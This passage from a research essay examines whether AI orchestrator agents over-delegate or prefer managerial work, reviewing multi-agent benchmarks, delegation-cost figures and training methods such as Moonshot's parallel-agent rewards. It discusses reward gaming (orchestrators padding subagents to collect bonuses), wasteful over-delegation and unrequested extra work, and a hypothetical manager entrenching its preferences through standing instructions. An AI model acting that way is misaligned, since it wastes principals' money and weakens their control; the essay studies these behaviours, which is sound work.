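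This is some evidence that naming a chief executive does not transform a team. But every game was bad, so any benefit from better organization would be hard to detect. The two measures are also averages for whole teams across the three prompts, so they can't show whether the chief executive wrote code or spent the 12 hours giving orders, and the game could have turned out the same either way.

### Teams that choose their own structure

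Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents more freedom. The agents had no roles or manager, and nobody assigned the work. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and could read and post on a shared forum at any time. The main experiments used teams of ten running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks such as writing formal proofs and speeding up programs for graphics chips.

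Leaders rarely emerged in the 707 team runs that Wang and colleagues analyzed. Only 5 runs had one agent giving most of the instructions throughout. All the agents still did some coordinating alongside their own experiments. They posted what they had tried and their scores, and some announced experiments in advance so that others would not repeat them. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, 88% of teammates took up this habit once one agent had started it.

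We would expect a bureau-shaping agent to keep the planning and get others to run the experiments, so this is evidence against the conjecture. It is weak evidence because the agents had little opportunity to delegate. An agent could make suggestions on the forum, but its teammates didn't have to follow them. Similarly, the New Zealand welfare officials could shed benefit payments only because another department was made to take them.

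Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned the work and collected the reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both teams with a forum and agents working independently. On the groundwater task, the best of ten teams with an orchestrator scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams with a forum. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to a bottleneck, since workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share discoveries only through it.

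This makes such tasks useful for testing the conjecture. If an agent took charge of a team when central management was known to lower the score, its choice could not be explained as good management. Researchers would need to establish for each task that central management lowers the score, because a manager can also help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results in experiments where agents for different users shared a budget.

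*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared several ways of organizing a group of agents. In one, a coordinator assigned a role to every other agent, and the others then worked in parallel. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks with several phases, the turn-taking groups scored 0.875 for quality and the coordinator's groups scored 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Turn-taking also scored about 12% higher with two other models.

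Free choice may not explain the difference, because the agents that took turns could also see one another's finished work, while those under the coordinator worked at the same time. In a smaller trial, agents that chose their roles independently and all at once scored 0.503, compared with the coordinator's 0.640, because they often duplicated one another's roles. An AI judge gave all these scores on artificial tasks, so they are a rough guide to performance on real work.

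The agents used their freedom to invent new roles for each task instead of settling into fixed positions. Groups of eight came up with 5,006 different role names over many tasks. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw. Withdrawing gets an agent out of routine work but does not give it planning or supervision to do, so it is not bureau-shaping.

Dochkina also reports that hierarchies stayed shallow. The longest chain of dependencies between agents grew only from one layer to two as groups expanded from 4 to 64 agents. But an agent can depend on another's result without taking orders from it. The variety of role names also doesn't show whether agents favoured coordination, because one agent could do all the planning under a new role name for each task.

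Anthropic saw a different kind of specialization when it gave 45 agents identical prompts and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and reviewed one another's findings. The work they divided up was searching, which is routine work in the sense used here. Anthropic had appointed a separate agent to make the final decisions, so the 45 agents could not take on the most senior judging job.

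An experiment that could reveal bureau-shaping would let any agent assign work to the others and start every agent with the same tools and instructions. It would also avoid words such as "lead" and "orchestrator" in the prompt, since they suggest how to behave. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) comes close to meeting this last condition. It studies whether roles emerge among a mix of models given two-line prompts that assign no roles and do not tell them how to behave.

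Mixing models could matter a great deal because copies of the same model often make the same choice. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. If all ten agents on a team preferred to manage, the team would probably have no clear leader. Counting leaders, as Wang and colleagues did, would miss this shared preference. A better measure would be the share of its effort each agent spends on planning and judging other agents' work, and whether that share stays high on tasks where it lowers the team's score.

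## When delegation pays, and when agents delegate anyway

Even an agent that cannot redesign its team usually decides, task by task, whether to do the work itself or hand it to a subagent. Researchers have measured these decisions, or their results, for more than a dozen models. Some models delegate far more than they need to and others far less. To judge whether a model delegates too much, we need to know when the benefits of delegation outweigh its drawbacks.

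### What delegation saves and what it costs

An agent works in steps, and the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. Providers charge a lower rate for text they have already processed. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input, 10 cents per million of repeated input and $10 per million of output.

Suppose the AI manager in the claims office opens a 5,000-token claim file at the start of a job that takes 100 steps. Reading the file costs 1 cent, and keeping it in context for the other 99 steps costs another 5 cents. A subagent running on the same model could read the file, finish in five steps and send back a short summary. This would cost about 2.4 cents, including the cost of reading 5,000 tokens of its own instructions. But in a job of ten steps, the manager could read the file and keep it in context for 1.5 cents, so delegating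 would cost more. The two options break even at about 29 steps, leaving aside the small cost of writing the task description and the summary.

Delegation also saves space in the context window, as in the earlier example of the hundred claim files. Subagents can work in parallel, though according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* this mainly makes a search more thorough. The extra computation often makes the whole job slower. Delegation can also save money, because a cheaper model can often handle the easy steps.

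Despite these savings, Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The agents use the extra tokens to repeat background for each agent, exchange messages and write summaries at each handoff, which also lose detail. In one experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

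Anthropic therefore advises developers to divide a job by the information each part needs rather than by type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also test it, because it already knows how the feature works. A bureau-shaping manager would instead keep the planning and delegate the execution. If an orchestrator did have this preference, it would probably lose detail when handing off work and make its principal pay for more tokens.

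Published advice on delegation conflicts in places. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for tasks that involve at least ten files or three independent parts, and advises against them for small jobs, edits to the same file and steps that depend on one another. Yet it also suggests separate subagents for designing, implementing and testing, a division that *Building multi-agent systems* warns against. A model that learned from such guides could delegate badly without favouring managerial work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about coding agents, thinks subagents are mainly useful for protecting the main agent's context, and that the main agent can debug and review its own work if it has enough tokens.

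### A small model for the legwork

Delegent is a harness that Gu and Lin built on Claude Code. In every task, a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive available, plans, decides what to delegate and produces the final code or answer. Subagents search, read and test using a small model that runs on the user's own hardware. A short instruction tells the frontier model to delegate investigation and checking but make the code changes itself. It also limits reports to 150 words and forbids keeping a task list.

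On 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 on its own and 29 with subagents running on Qwen3.8-27B. Delegating cut GPT-6.1-Sol's cost by 67%, from $2.11 to 70 cents per task. On 694 search questions, it gave 663 correct answers either way, and its cost fell by 59%. These figures exclude the cost of running Qwen. At commercial prices for Qwen, a DeepSWE task would still cost 38% as much as it did without subagents. But the median task took 38 minutes with subagents, up from 25.

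Delegation saved more on longer jobs. On coding tasks that the frontier model could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut the cost by about 40%, but raised it in 11% of cases. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, it typically cut the cost by about three-quarters and never raised it.

GPT-6.1-Sol's behavior without the instruction is more relevant to the conjecture. Under Claude Code's default settings, it started subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks. Those subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol and accounted for 53% of the cost. When Gu and Lin added the instruction but kept the subagents on the same model, the cost fell by 40% and the number of solved tasks rose from 29 to 34, so the model had been organizing its work wastefully.

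This doesn't prove that the orchestrator had been delegating too much. Nobody knows what the model would have cost without subagents, because no trial switched them off. In the runs with Qwen, the subagents made 82 calls per task, not far below the default of 92 or so. The orchestrator's turns fell much further, from 84 to 46. It ran fewer tests and dropped nearly all of the 23 calls per task that it had used to keep a task list and message subagents. A bureau-shaping agent might well produce surplus coordination work like this, but so would a model that had just learned to keep lists.

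The instruction also describes the subagents as small and far cheaper than the frontier model. Unless Gu and Lin changed this wording for the same-model trial, it was false there, and the model may have acted on the wrong prices.

The choice of what to delegate mattered more than the worker's ability. MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough for a laptop, solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks alone. With MiniCPM5-2B as its subagent, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 22 of the 50 tasks without the instruction and 30 with it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) reports less success when small models wrote the code. In one set of 45 completed trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 45 when it wrote the code itself, 12 when it delegated the coding to Nemotron Cascade 2, and none when it delegated to Qwen3-Coder. Coding directly also cost less per success. Strict formatting rules explain some of the failures, since 19 of 36 pieces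 of code rejected only for renamed parameters worked. Jain's results come from one engineer's private records, but they fit Delegent's.

The economical arrangement in Delegent therefore only partly resembles a bureau-shaped one. The lead model delegates the reading and testing but keeps the main production work of writing the code, whereas Dunleavy's officials would delegate their main production work too.

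### When the handoff changes the question

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested delegation on a task that should suit it well. Agents had to look up several facts, such as the release years of five books, and no answer depended on another. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator had no search tool. It either had to send each question to a subagent or could choose between delegating and answering from memory.

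The experiment covered four models and four kinds of fact, with separate questions from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data end). Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy across the resulting 32 comparisons. Orchestrators that had to delegate did worse than the single agent in 21 comparisons, and those that could choose whether to delegate did worse in 22.

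| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

The largest loss was on GDP growth figures for 2025. GPT-5 got 89% right as a single agent, 43% when it could choose whether to delegate and 35% when it had to delegate. The delegating teams could run up to twice as many searches in total, so a shortage of searches doesn't explain the results.

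Many of the errors began with the task description. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a novel published in 2026, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so the final answer was wrong. Similarly, a manager in the claims office that mistook a home policy for a car policy could get an accurate answer from the wrong records.

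Delegation also hid failures from the orchestrators. When a website refused access, the single agent could see which source had failed and try another, and still got 73% of the affected items right. The orchestrators saw only their subagents' final answers and got 54% right when they had to delegate and 52% when they could choose whether to. Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report such failures. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on the GDP questions by 8 or 9 percentage points but lowered another model's, GPT-OSS, by about as much.

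Delegent avoided such losses on its search questions, and several differences could explain why. Its subagents receive the original question along with the subtask, and the harness checks whether the evidence they quote appears in the source. The lead model can also make small checks itself, and it is newer than GPT-5 and the other models in *Lost in Delegation*, which date from 2025. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

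*Lost in Delegation* provides less evidence on whether agents delegate too readily, because the only alternative was relying on memory, which orchestrators with a choice did for 21% of the items. Still, some delegation was unnecessary. Orchestrators sent the same task out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

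Developers can overdo delegation as well. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider merging some of their subagents back into the main agent. In several business deployments, a single agent with "skills" (sets of instructions it loads when needed) often did better work than a team of subagents, often at lower cost. One company had put a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service agent, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

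Anthropic would keep subagents where a crowded context measurably harms the work, where tasks can run in parallel in separate contexts, or where one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It blames much of the unnecessary use of subagents on companies that give each team its own, so the system copies their organization chart. If models learn from examples of such systems, they could copy the structure without having any preference for managing.

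### Whether agents choose well

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models delegate when they have to. It tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, from diagnosing computer failures to writing survey articles. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve the problem itself, so the scores cannot show whether it should have delegated. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5. Four other models scored between 38 and 41, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, scored 25.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, but as an orchestrator it could call on other models. The strongest orchestrators had no single-agent score for comparison.

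Running more subagents did not guarantee faster work. Kimi K2.5 had the most running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. An AI judge rated the orchestrators lower on combining results than on dividing up the job or assigning the parts. Combining results is coordination work, so a manager that delegates in order to focus on coordination would be keeping a task that models do relatively badly.

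*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring the delegation decision itself. It contains 166 tasks from settings such as course administration, online retail and financial research. Annotators judged that 89 of them called for subagents and 77 did not. The over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which the agent delegated, and the under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 on which it did not.

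| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Cost relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 2.0 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | 2.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 1.9 times |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 1.0 times |
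| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 1.7 times |

The last column is calculated from the cost index that Ding and colleagues report, and it covers only tasks that the model both delegated and completed.

Down the table, under-delegation rises whenever over-delegation falls. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they delegate, and less in how well they judge when to do it. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks where the annotators saw no need to and on 92.2% of those where they saw a need, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of task. Kimi K3 distinguished best, with rates of 16.8% and 49.5%, and was the only model that did better with subagents than alone on success, efficiency and cost. The high under-delegation rates at the bottom of the table somewhat support the developers' complaints about orchestrators that do most of the work themselves.

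The rates also depend heavily on which subagents are available. DeepSeek-V4-Flash over-delegated on 9.0% of tasks when it had three general-purpose subagents (a planner, an explorer and a coder). On the same tasks, the rate rose to 57.1% when it had the same planner and six specialists, such as a financial market analyst. A preference for planning doesn't obviously explain such a large change. The prompts also contained rules for delegating and worked examples, which a model might simply imitate.

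The annotators' judgments also need some caution, because they aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the main agent's context, neither of which accounts for cost. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' delegation plans, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and needed slightly fewer steps, but cost about 3.2 times as much. A principal who cares about money might therefore welcome some of what *MS-Eval* counts as under-delegation. The over-delegation figures are more persuasive, because even annotators who favoured parallel work saw no need for subagents on those tasks.

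None of these rates shows whether an agent is keeping the coordination work for itself. *MS-Eval* counts an agent as delegating if it starts any subagent other than the planner. A more direct measure would be how often each model uses the planner, since a bureau-shaping agent should leave the planner unused and use the other subagents heavily.

Anthropic's prompting guides suggest that the balance can shift between versions of a model. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* presents the model's greater reliability in starting and managing parallel subagents as an improvement. The problems listed in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* include a lead agent that sits idle while its subagents work, but not surplus subagents. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that sessions may start more subagents than the task needs, which it lists as a difference from earlier models. It recommends setting expectations for subagents.

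Anthropic gives no rates, so the size of the change is unknown. A general tendency to do more than the task requires could also explain the change. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 sometimes makes unrequested fixes and adds more test files than needed. The model does this extra routine work itself, which a bureau-shaping agent would avoid.

### An equal-cost test

Excess delegation could come from bureau-shaping, but it could equally come from the honest miscalculation discussed earlier or from a habit copied from guides, prompts or other systems. The experiments so far vary the model, the workers or the instructions. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that holds price and quality equal and varies only the kind of work. In the earlier delegation model, *a* would equal *h* + *w* + *e* and *k* would be 1, so the choice would depend only on *t*, the agent's distaste or liking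 for the task.

The test could run as follows in the claims office:

1. Researchers write pairs of short tasks of similar length and difficulty. The agent might check thirty accident dates against the policies (routine work) or rank thirty claims by how closely someone should inspect them (coordination work).
2. The same model does each task many times, both directly and through a subagent, while the researchers measure the tokens and errors.
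3. They adjust the subagent's price until both options cost the same in total, including the handoff and the checking. They drop any task on which the error rates differ.
4. The agent gets one task per session, along with the measured costs and error rates, and chooses whether to delegate it. The session then ends, so saving context space has no value. The prompt calls the agent neither a manager nor a worker.
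5. The researchers repeat the test without the cost figures, and then with higher and lower prices for the subagent.

| Explanation | Choices at equal cost | Effect of changing the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Delegates both kinds of work about equally often | A small price difference decides the choice |
| General habit of delegating | Delegates both kinds very often | Keeps delegating when the price rises somewhat |
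| Poor calibration | Little difference once it has the cost figures | Errors return when the figures are missing |
| Task preference | Delegates the date checks and keeps the ranking | Changes its choice when the price difference outweighs the preference |

The price changes also measure how strong a preference is. Suppose the agent keeps delegating the date checks until delegating them costs 3 cents more than doing them itself, and keeps doing the ranking itself until delegating it would save more than 3 cents. Then its preference is worth about 3 cents on each task.

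The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent is copying a habit. A model may have seen many examples in which a lead agent plans while subagents search, and copying them would produce the same choices as a task preference. The researchers could test this by reversing the titles, calling the agent a worker and its helper a planner. If the agent then gives away the ranking and keeps the date checks, it was following the titles. If it still keeps the ranking, and does the same with unfamiliar tasks that no guide covers, it has a task preference in the sense used here, even if it learned it by copying.

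Gu and Lin came closest to this test when they ran both the orchestrator and its subagents on GPT-6.1-Sol. The price per token was the same for both, but the trial did not equalize the total cost of doing a task with that of delegating it, or compare different kinds of work.

The choices would be cheap to collect. Telling a 60% delegation rate from a 50% rate takes a little under 400 sessions for each kind of work, by the usual statistical standards. At 10 cents a session, two kinds of work would cost about $80, plus the cost of measuring costs and errors beforehand. Matching quality would be harder, because a plan, unlike a date check, usually has no right answer. One way around this is to use old claims and score each ranking by how many known frauds it places near the top.

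## How training could give an orchestrator a preference for managing

If an equal-cost test showed an orchestrator keeping the planning and giving away the data entry, we would still need to explain that preference. In Dunleavy's theory, officials enjoy advising ministers more than processing payments. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a tendency left by its training, which could plausibly arise in two ways. Developers now train some models to delegate, and such a model might keep delegating when it brings no benefit. Training might also incline a model towards certain kinds of task, such as difficult ones, so that it passes the others to subagents. These two explanations need separate evidence, because a model trained to delegate may hand over interesting and dull work alike.

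### Teaching a model to delegate by example

In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to delegate during long web searches for obscure facts. They first built a harness in which the main agent can search the web, open pages, look up academic papers, run code and start subagents. The subagents have the same tools except the one for delegating.

Lan and colleagues tell the main agent in its instructions that its core work is to divide up the task, assign the parts, check the results and draw the conclusions. They add, "Delegate the actual search, visit, and grunt work to subagents." The main agent should do a subtask itself only if it is obviously simple and takes a few steps. It must also keep the most important judgments, such as which hypothesis to pursue and which of two conflicting reports to believe. This is close to the job that Dunleavy's officials want, but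 the main agent is given it for a practical reason, to save its context window for planning.

Lan and colleagues then turned this behaviour into training data:

1. They ran models in the harness on questions from two public collections and recorded every step. In some runs, one model acted as both main agent and subagent. In others, a stronger model managed a weaker one, because unreliable reports forced it to divide up the work more carefully and check the results more strictly.
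2. They kept a run only if the final answer was correct. They also removed examples with faults such as repeated identical searches or invented citations.
3. They trained an existing research model, Tongyi DeepResearch, to reproduce the recorded reasoning and tool calls.
4. They tested the trained model, SearchSwarm, on four sets of hard research questions.

| Test | Score before training | Score after training | Share of the main agent's tool calls that delegate |
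|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 68.1 | Over 70% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 46.7 | 73.3 | Over 70% |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 82.5 | 43–51% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0 | 80.8 | 43–51% |

Before the training, Tongyi DeepResearch never delegated in this harness, although it had the tool and the instructions to do so. Other models need less help to delegate. On 200 of the BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without the delegation tool, 50.0 with the tool and 57.7 with the full harness. The full harness also made it delegate much more often.

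Better delegation explains only part of SearchSwarm's improvement. When Lan and colleagues took the delegation tool away from the trained model, it still scored 52.0 on the 200 questions, against 43.5 for the original. They think it had also learned to break problems down and track its progress.

None of this shows that SearchSwarm prefers managing. Lan and colleagues tested it with the instructions to delegate still in place, so it may have learned only to follow them. The main agent also did some routine work itself. On GAIA, running code made up 11.6% of its tool calls, compared with 4.0% of its subagents' calls.

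The way SearchSwarm's developers selected its training data is more of a concern. They checked whether the final answer was right, but the filters they describe don't check whether each handoff was worth making. A run with three useful subagents and four useless ones could therefore become a training example. A model trained on such runs might also use unnecessary subagents to process thirty simple insurance claims. Researchers could test this by giving SearchSwarm small jobs and the delegation tool without encouraging it to delegate.

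### Rewarding parallel work

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, describes a "swarm" in which the orchestrator learns while its subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Training therefore improves only the orchestrator's part of the work. Its reward is

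*r* = λ₁*r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂*r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>

where *r*<sub>perf</sub> measures how well the whole task turned out, *r*<sub>parallel</sub> is a bonus for starting subagents, and *r*<sub>finish</sub> is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

The bonus for starting subagents corrects a failure that the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. A model that is new to delegation will probably delegate badly, so it scores better by working alone and gets no practice. The bonus rewards it for delegating so that it can learn.

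But an orchestrator can also earn that bonus by starting many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism, and they added the bonus for finished subtasks to prevent it. That may not be enough, because the AI manager in the claims office could ask fifty subagents to each confirm that one policy number has ten digits. All of them would finish and the manager would collect both bonuses, but no claim would be closer to settlement.

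The Kimi Team also reduce both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the same reason, that an orchestrator could otherwise keep collecting bonuses for surplus subagents and padded work. But it describes the parallel bonus differently, as a reward for a real gain in speed over working step by step, which would be harder to exploit than a bonus for starting subagents. Moonshot has not published enough detail for outsiders to repeat the training and check.

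Removing the bonuses may not remove a habit they have already created. In Moonshot's method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that score above the average. Suppose it makes four attempts at a batch of claims, all successful and worth 1 point each. Two involve needless delegation, which earns a bonus of 0.2. The average is then 1.1, so training makes needless delegation more likely. Once the bonus is gone, all four attempts score 1, so none is above average and training on this batch neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. Training would weaken it only if needless delegation caused some failures or carried a penalty.

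Moonshot does limit how long the orchestrator can take, using a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = Σ<sub>t</sub> (*S*<sub>main</sub> + max<sub>i</sub> *S*<sub>sub,i</sub>)

At each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator handles ten claims alone at six steps each, it uses 60 critical steps. If it starts ten subagents at once, it uses one step and the slowest subagent uses six, for a total of 7. If it also starts another fifty subagents that each spend six steps on nothing useful, the total work rises from 61 steps to 361, but the critical steps stay at 7.

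The Kimi Team point out that surplus subagents bring little benefit under this measure. They also carry no penalty for the orchestrator unless one of them is slower than the rest. In the earlier delegation model, the orchestrator would learn a low *k* (little weight on burdens borne by others) rather than a distaste for the work itself. Moonshot's wider training includes a separate reward for saving tokens, but the orchestrator's formula has no term for tokens that its subagents use.

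The swarm improved results. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 as a plain single agent, 74.9 when it could clear old material from its context window, and 78.4 as a swarm. On WideSearch, which involves gathering many separate facts, its score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 and it worked up to 4.5 times as fast. The orchestrator ran more subagents in parallel as training went on, but this doesn't show that it delegated too much, because Moonshot had designed many of the training tasks so that an agent working step by step would run out of time.

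There is also some evidence that this sort of training need not make a model delegate too much. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, was one of the more restrained delegators in the tests by Ding and colleagues, though it may have been trained differently. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would help stop models from starting 50 agents for a simple task. Training could do this if the reward included the cost of all 50.

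### Which tasks models choose

Training may affect which tasks a model chooses even if nobody rewards it for delegating. Anthropic measures models' task preferences in the welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs to find which features predicted the model's preferences. For all the models tested, the best predictors were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was.

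Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with task difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for "agency", meaning complex tasks that let it explore on its own. The officials in Dunleavy's theory similarly like discretion and innovative work. But liking difficult tasks is different from liking management, as four tasks from the claims office illustrate. The predictions in the table are inferences.

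| Task | Type of work | If the manager prefers coordination | If the manager prefers difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy figures from repair invoices | Easy, routine | Delegates | Delegates |
| Trace a forged invoice through suppliers' records | Difficult, routine | Delegates | Keeps |
| Write a short monthly report to the director | Easy, coordination | Keeps | Delegates |
| Decide which unusual claims need a closer look | Difficult, coordination | Keeps | Keeps |

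The forged invoice and the monthly report are useful tests. In many jobs, coordination is also the difficult part, so a manager that likes difficulty will look like a bureau-shaper. But that manager should keep a hard search for itself rather than delegate it. The preference for exploring should have the same effect, since much of the work SearchSwarm's main agent gives its subagents is exploring. Mythos Preview's preferences might therefore make it worse at delegating research and better at delegating paperwork.

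A preference for helpful tasks could also work against bureau-shaping. Checking whether a policy was in force is dull but useful to the insurer. A manager that cares more about helpfulness than difficulty may be content to do it.

These results don't directly show whether models avoid repetitive work, because an easy task need not be repetitive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that when Mythos 5.1 expresses negative feelings in ordinary use, it is almost always because it has failed at a task. This is slight evidence that models may not mind repetitive work much, since we might expect Mythos 5.1 to express negative feelings about such work too if it bothered the model greatly. But a model can avoid a task without complaining about it.

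Preferences can also change from one model to the next. Before Mythos Preview, no model in Anthropic's tests had shown a statistically significant preference for agency. An insurer that upgraded its manager could therefore see a different division of labour without changing any instructions. The changes may be slowing, at least in the welfare assessments as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the November assessment of Mythos 5.2.

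Choosing between two tasks also differs from deciding whether to delegate one. A manager might pick the forged invoice over the date checks every time, yet do the date checks itself when they are the only work it has. Researchers could test whether the two choices are related by ranking tasks through paired comparisons, then offering each task in the equal-cost test, where the model can hand it to a subagent. If the model delegates low-ranked tasks more often at the same cost and quality, its preferences affect how it delegates. If the ranking doesn't predict what it delegates, the paired comparisons are a poor guide to bureau-shaping.

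### Is it really a preference?

A model's stated preferences may have little to do with its behavior. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's most common concern in welfare interviews is that its answers may be unreliable, since it might give positive ones only because of its training. Choices between tasks are better evidence than interviews, but they can have the same weakness. A model may have learned that a good assistant chooses hard and helpful tasks, but this might not affect how it runs a claims office.

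Choices can also depend on how a request is worded. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, shows no aversion to tasks worded coldly or contemptuously. An earlier model might therefore delegate more when given a curt order to check two hundred dates than when asked politely, even though the work is identical. To rule this out, researchers would have to word each task in several ways and see whether the model's choice stays the same.

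Imitation is another possible explanation. Models learn from human writing, in which managers set priorities and hold meetings while assistants do the filing. A model put in charge of subagents may continue this pattern, keeping the planning and delegating the data entry as a bureau-shaper would.

Tongyi DeepResearch never delegated until Lan and colleagues trained it to, which suggests that imitating human managers is not enough to make a model delegate. They say that ordinary text rarely shows several agents explicitly coordinating their work. But Tongyi DeepResearch had already learned to do research by itself, which may have overridden anything it had picked up about managers. Human writing could also influence what a model delegates once other training has taught it how to delegate.

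A manager that learned by imitating people should follow human customs even where they make no sense for software. People give copying to assistants because it is slow and tedious, but a model can copy two hundred figures in seconds. If the manager delegates copying even when doing it directly would use fewer resources, but keeps equally simple work that human managers usually do themselves, such as signing off a letter, imitation is a more likely explanation. A manager trained for parallel work should instead delegate anything that splits into independent parts, including planning, and keep jobs that don't split, however dull.

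One reply to all these objections is that bureau-shaping is a claim about behaviour. In the earlier example, each needlessly delegated batch of date checks costs the insurer 2 cents, whether the cause is something like boredom, a bonus during training or a habit copied from novels about office life. We can measure this loss without knowing whether the manager feels anything.

The reply works well against the doubts about feelings and the imitation objection. It does not answer the problem of wording, because a task preference has to be stable. If a friendlier request gets the manager to do the date checks itself, the insurer has a problem with its prompts, and it would be misleading to say the manager prefers planning. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. A new job title might change an imitator's behaviour but would probably do little about a habit learned through reinforcement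 learning.

### From a habit to a lasting reorganization

Delegating too many date checks is wasteful, but a manager can reorganize the claims office only if it has some control over the structure that later sessions will work in. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would stop fixing the roles and number of subagents in advance and let trained models decide. The Kimi swarm already works this way. According to Kimi, the model can create up to 100 subagents for a task without predefined roles or workflow. But subagents created for a single task leave no permanent structure behind unless something saves them.

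Three further powers could make the structure last: memory across sessions, authority to write standing instructions, and freedom to create permanent subagents. Any account of how they would work in the claims office is an inference.

A manager with memory might record in January that it delegated the date checks and that everything went well. In February it reads the note and delegates them again. After a year it has twelve reports of successful delegation and none of doing the checks itself, so it can't see that it could have done them for less. Memory could also correct the habit, but only if the manager sometimes does the checks itself and records what they cost.

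Standing instructions are stronger, because later sessions have to follow them. If the manager writes that date checks always go to a subagent, and the insurer then replaces the model with one that has no task preference, the new model will still follow the rule and delegate the checks, so the old model's preference will persist. Something similar could happen without a written rule if a developer trained the next model on records of the office's work, much as Lan and colleagues trained SearchSwarm on records from their harness.

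Creating a permanent subagent can make it more expensive for a manager to do the work itself. Suppose the manager creates a policy-checking subagent and moves the guide to the policy database from its own instructions to the subagent's. Before the move, a batch of date checks cost 10 cents if the manager did it and 12 if it delegated. Now the manager would have to look up the guide each time, which raises its own cost to 13 cents and makes delegating cheaper. New Zealand's welfare department did something comparable when it put its services into separate business units, which made them easier to detach years later. An auditor who compared the two costs after the change would conclude that the manager was right to delegate. The auditor would need the earlier figures to see that the insurer used to pay 10 cents for the same work.

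## When the work goes to outside contractors

The insurer could undo that change in an afternoon by moving the policy guide back into the manager's instructions. If the manager had instead signed a one-year contract with an outside firm to check policies, the insurer would have to wait for it to expire or pay to leave early. A manager has much less control over a contractor than over a subagent.

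| | Subagent | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the work | The harness can log every step | The manager sees what the contractor sends |
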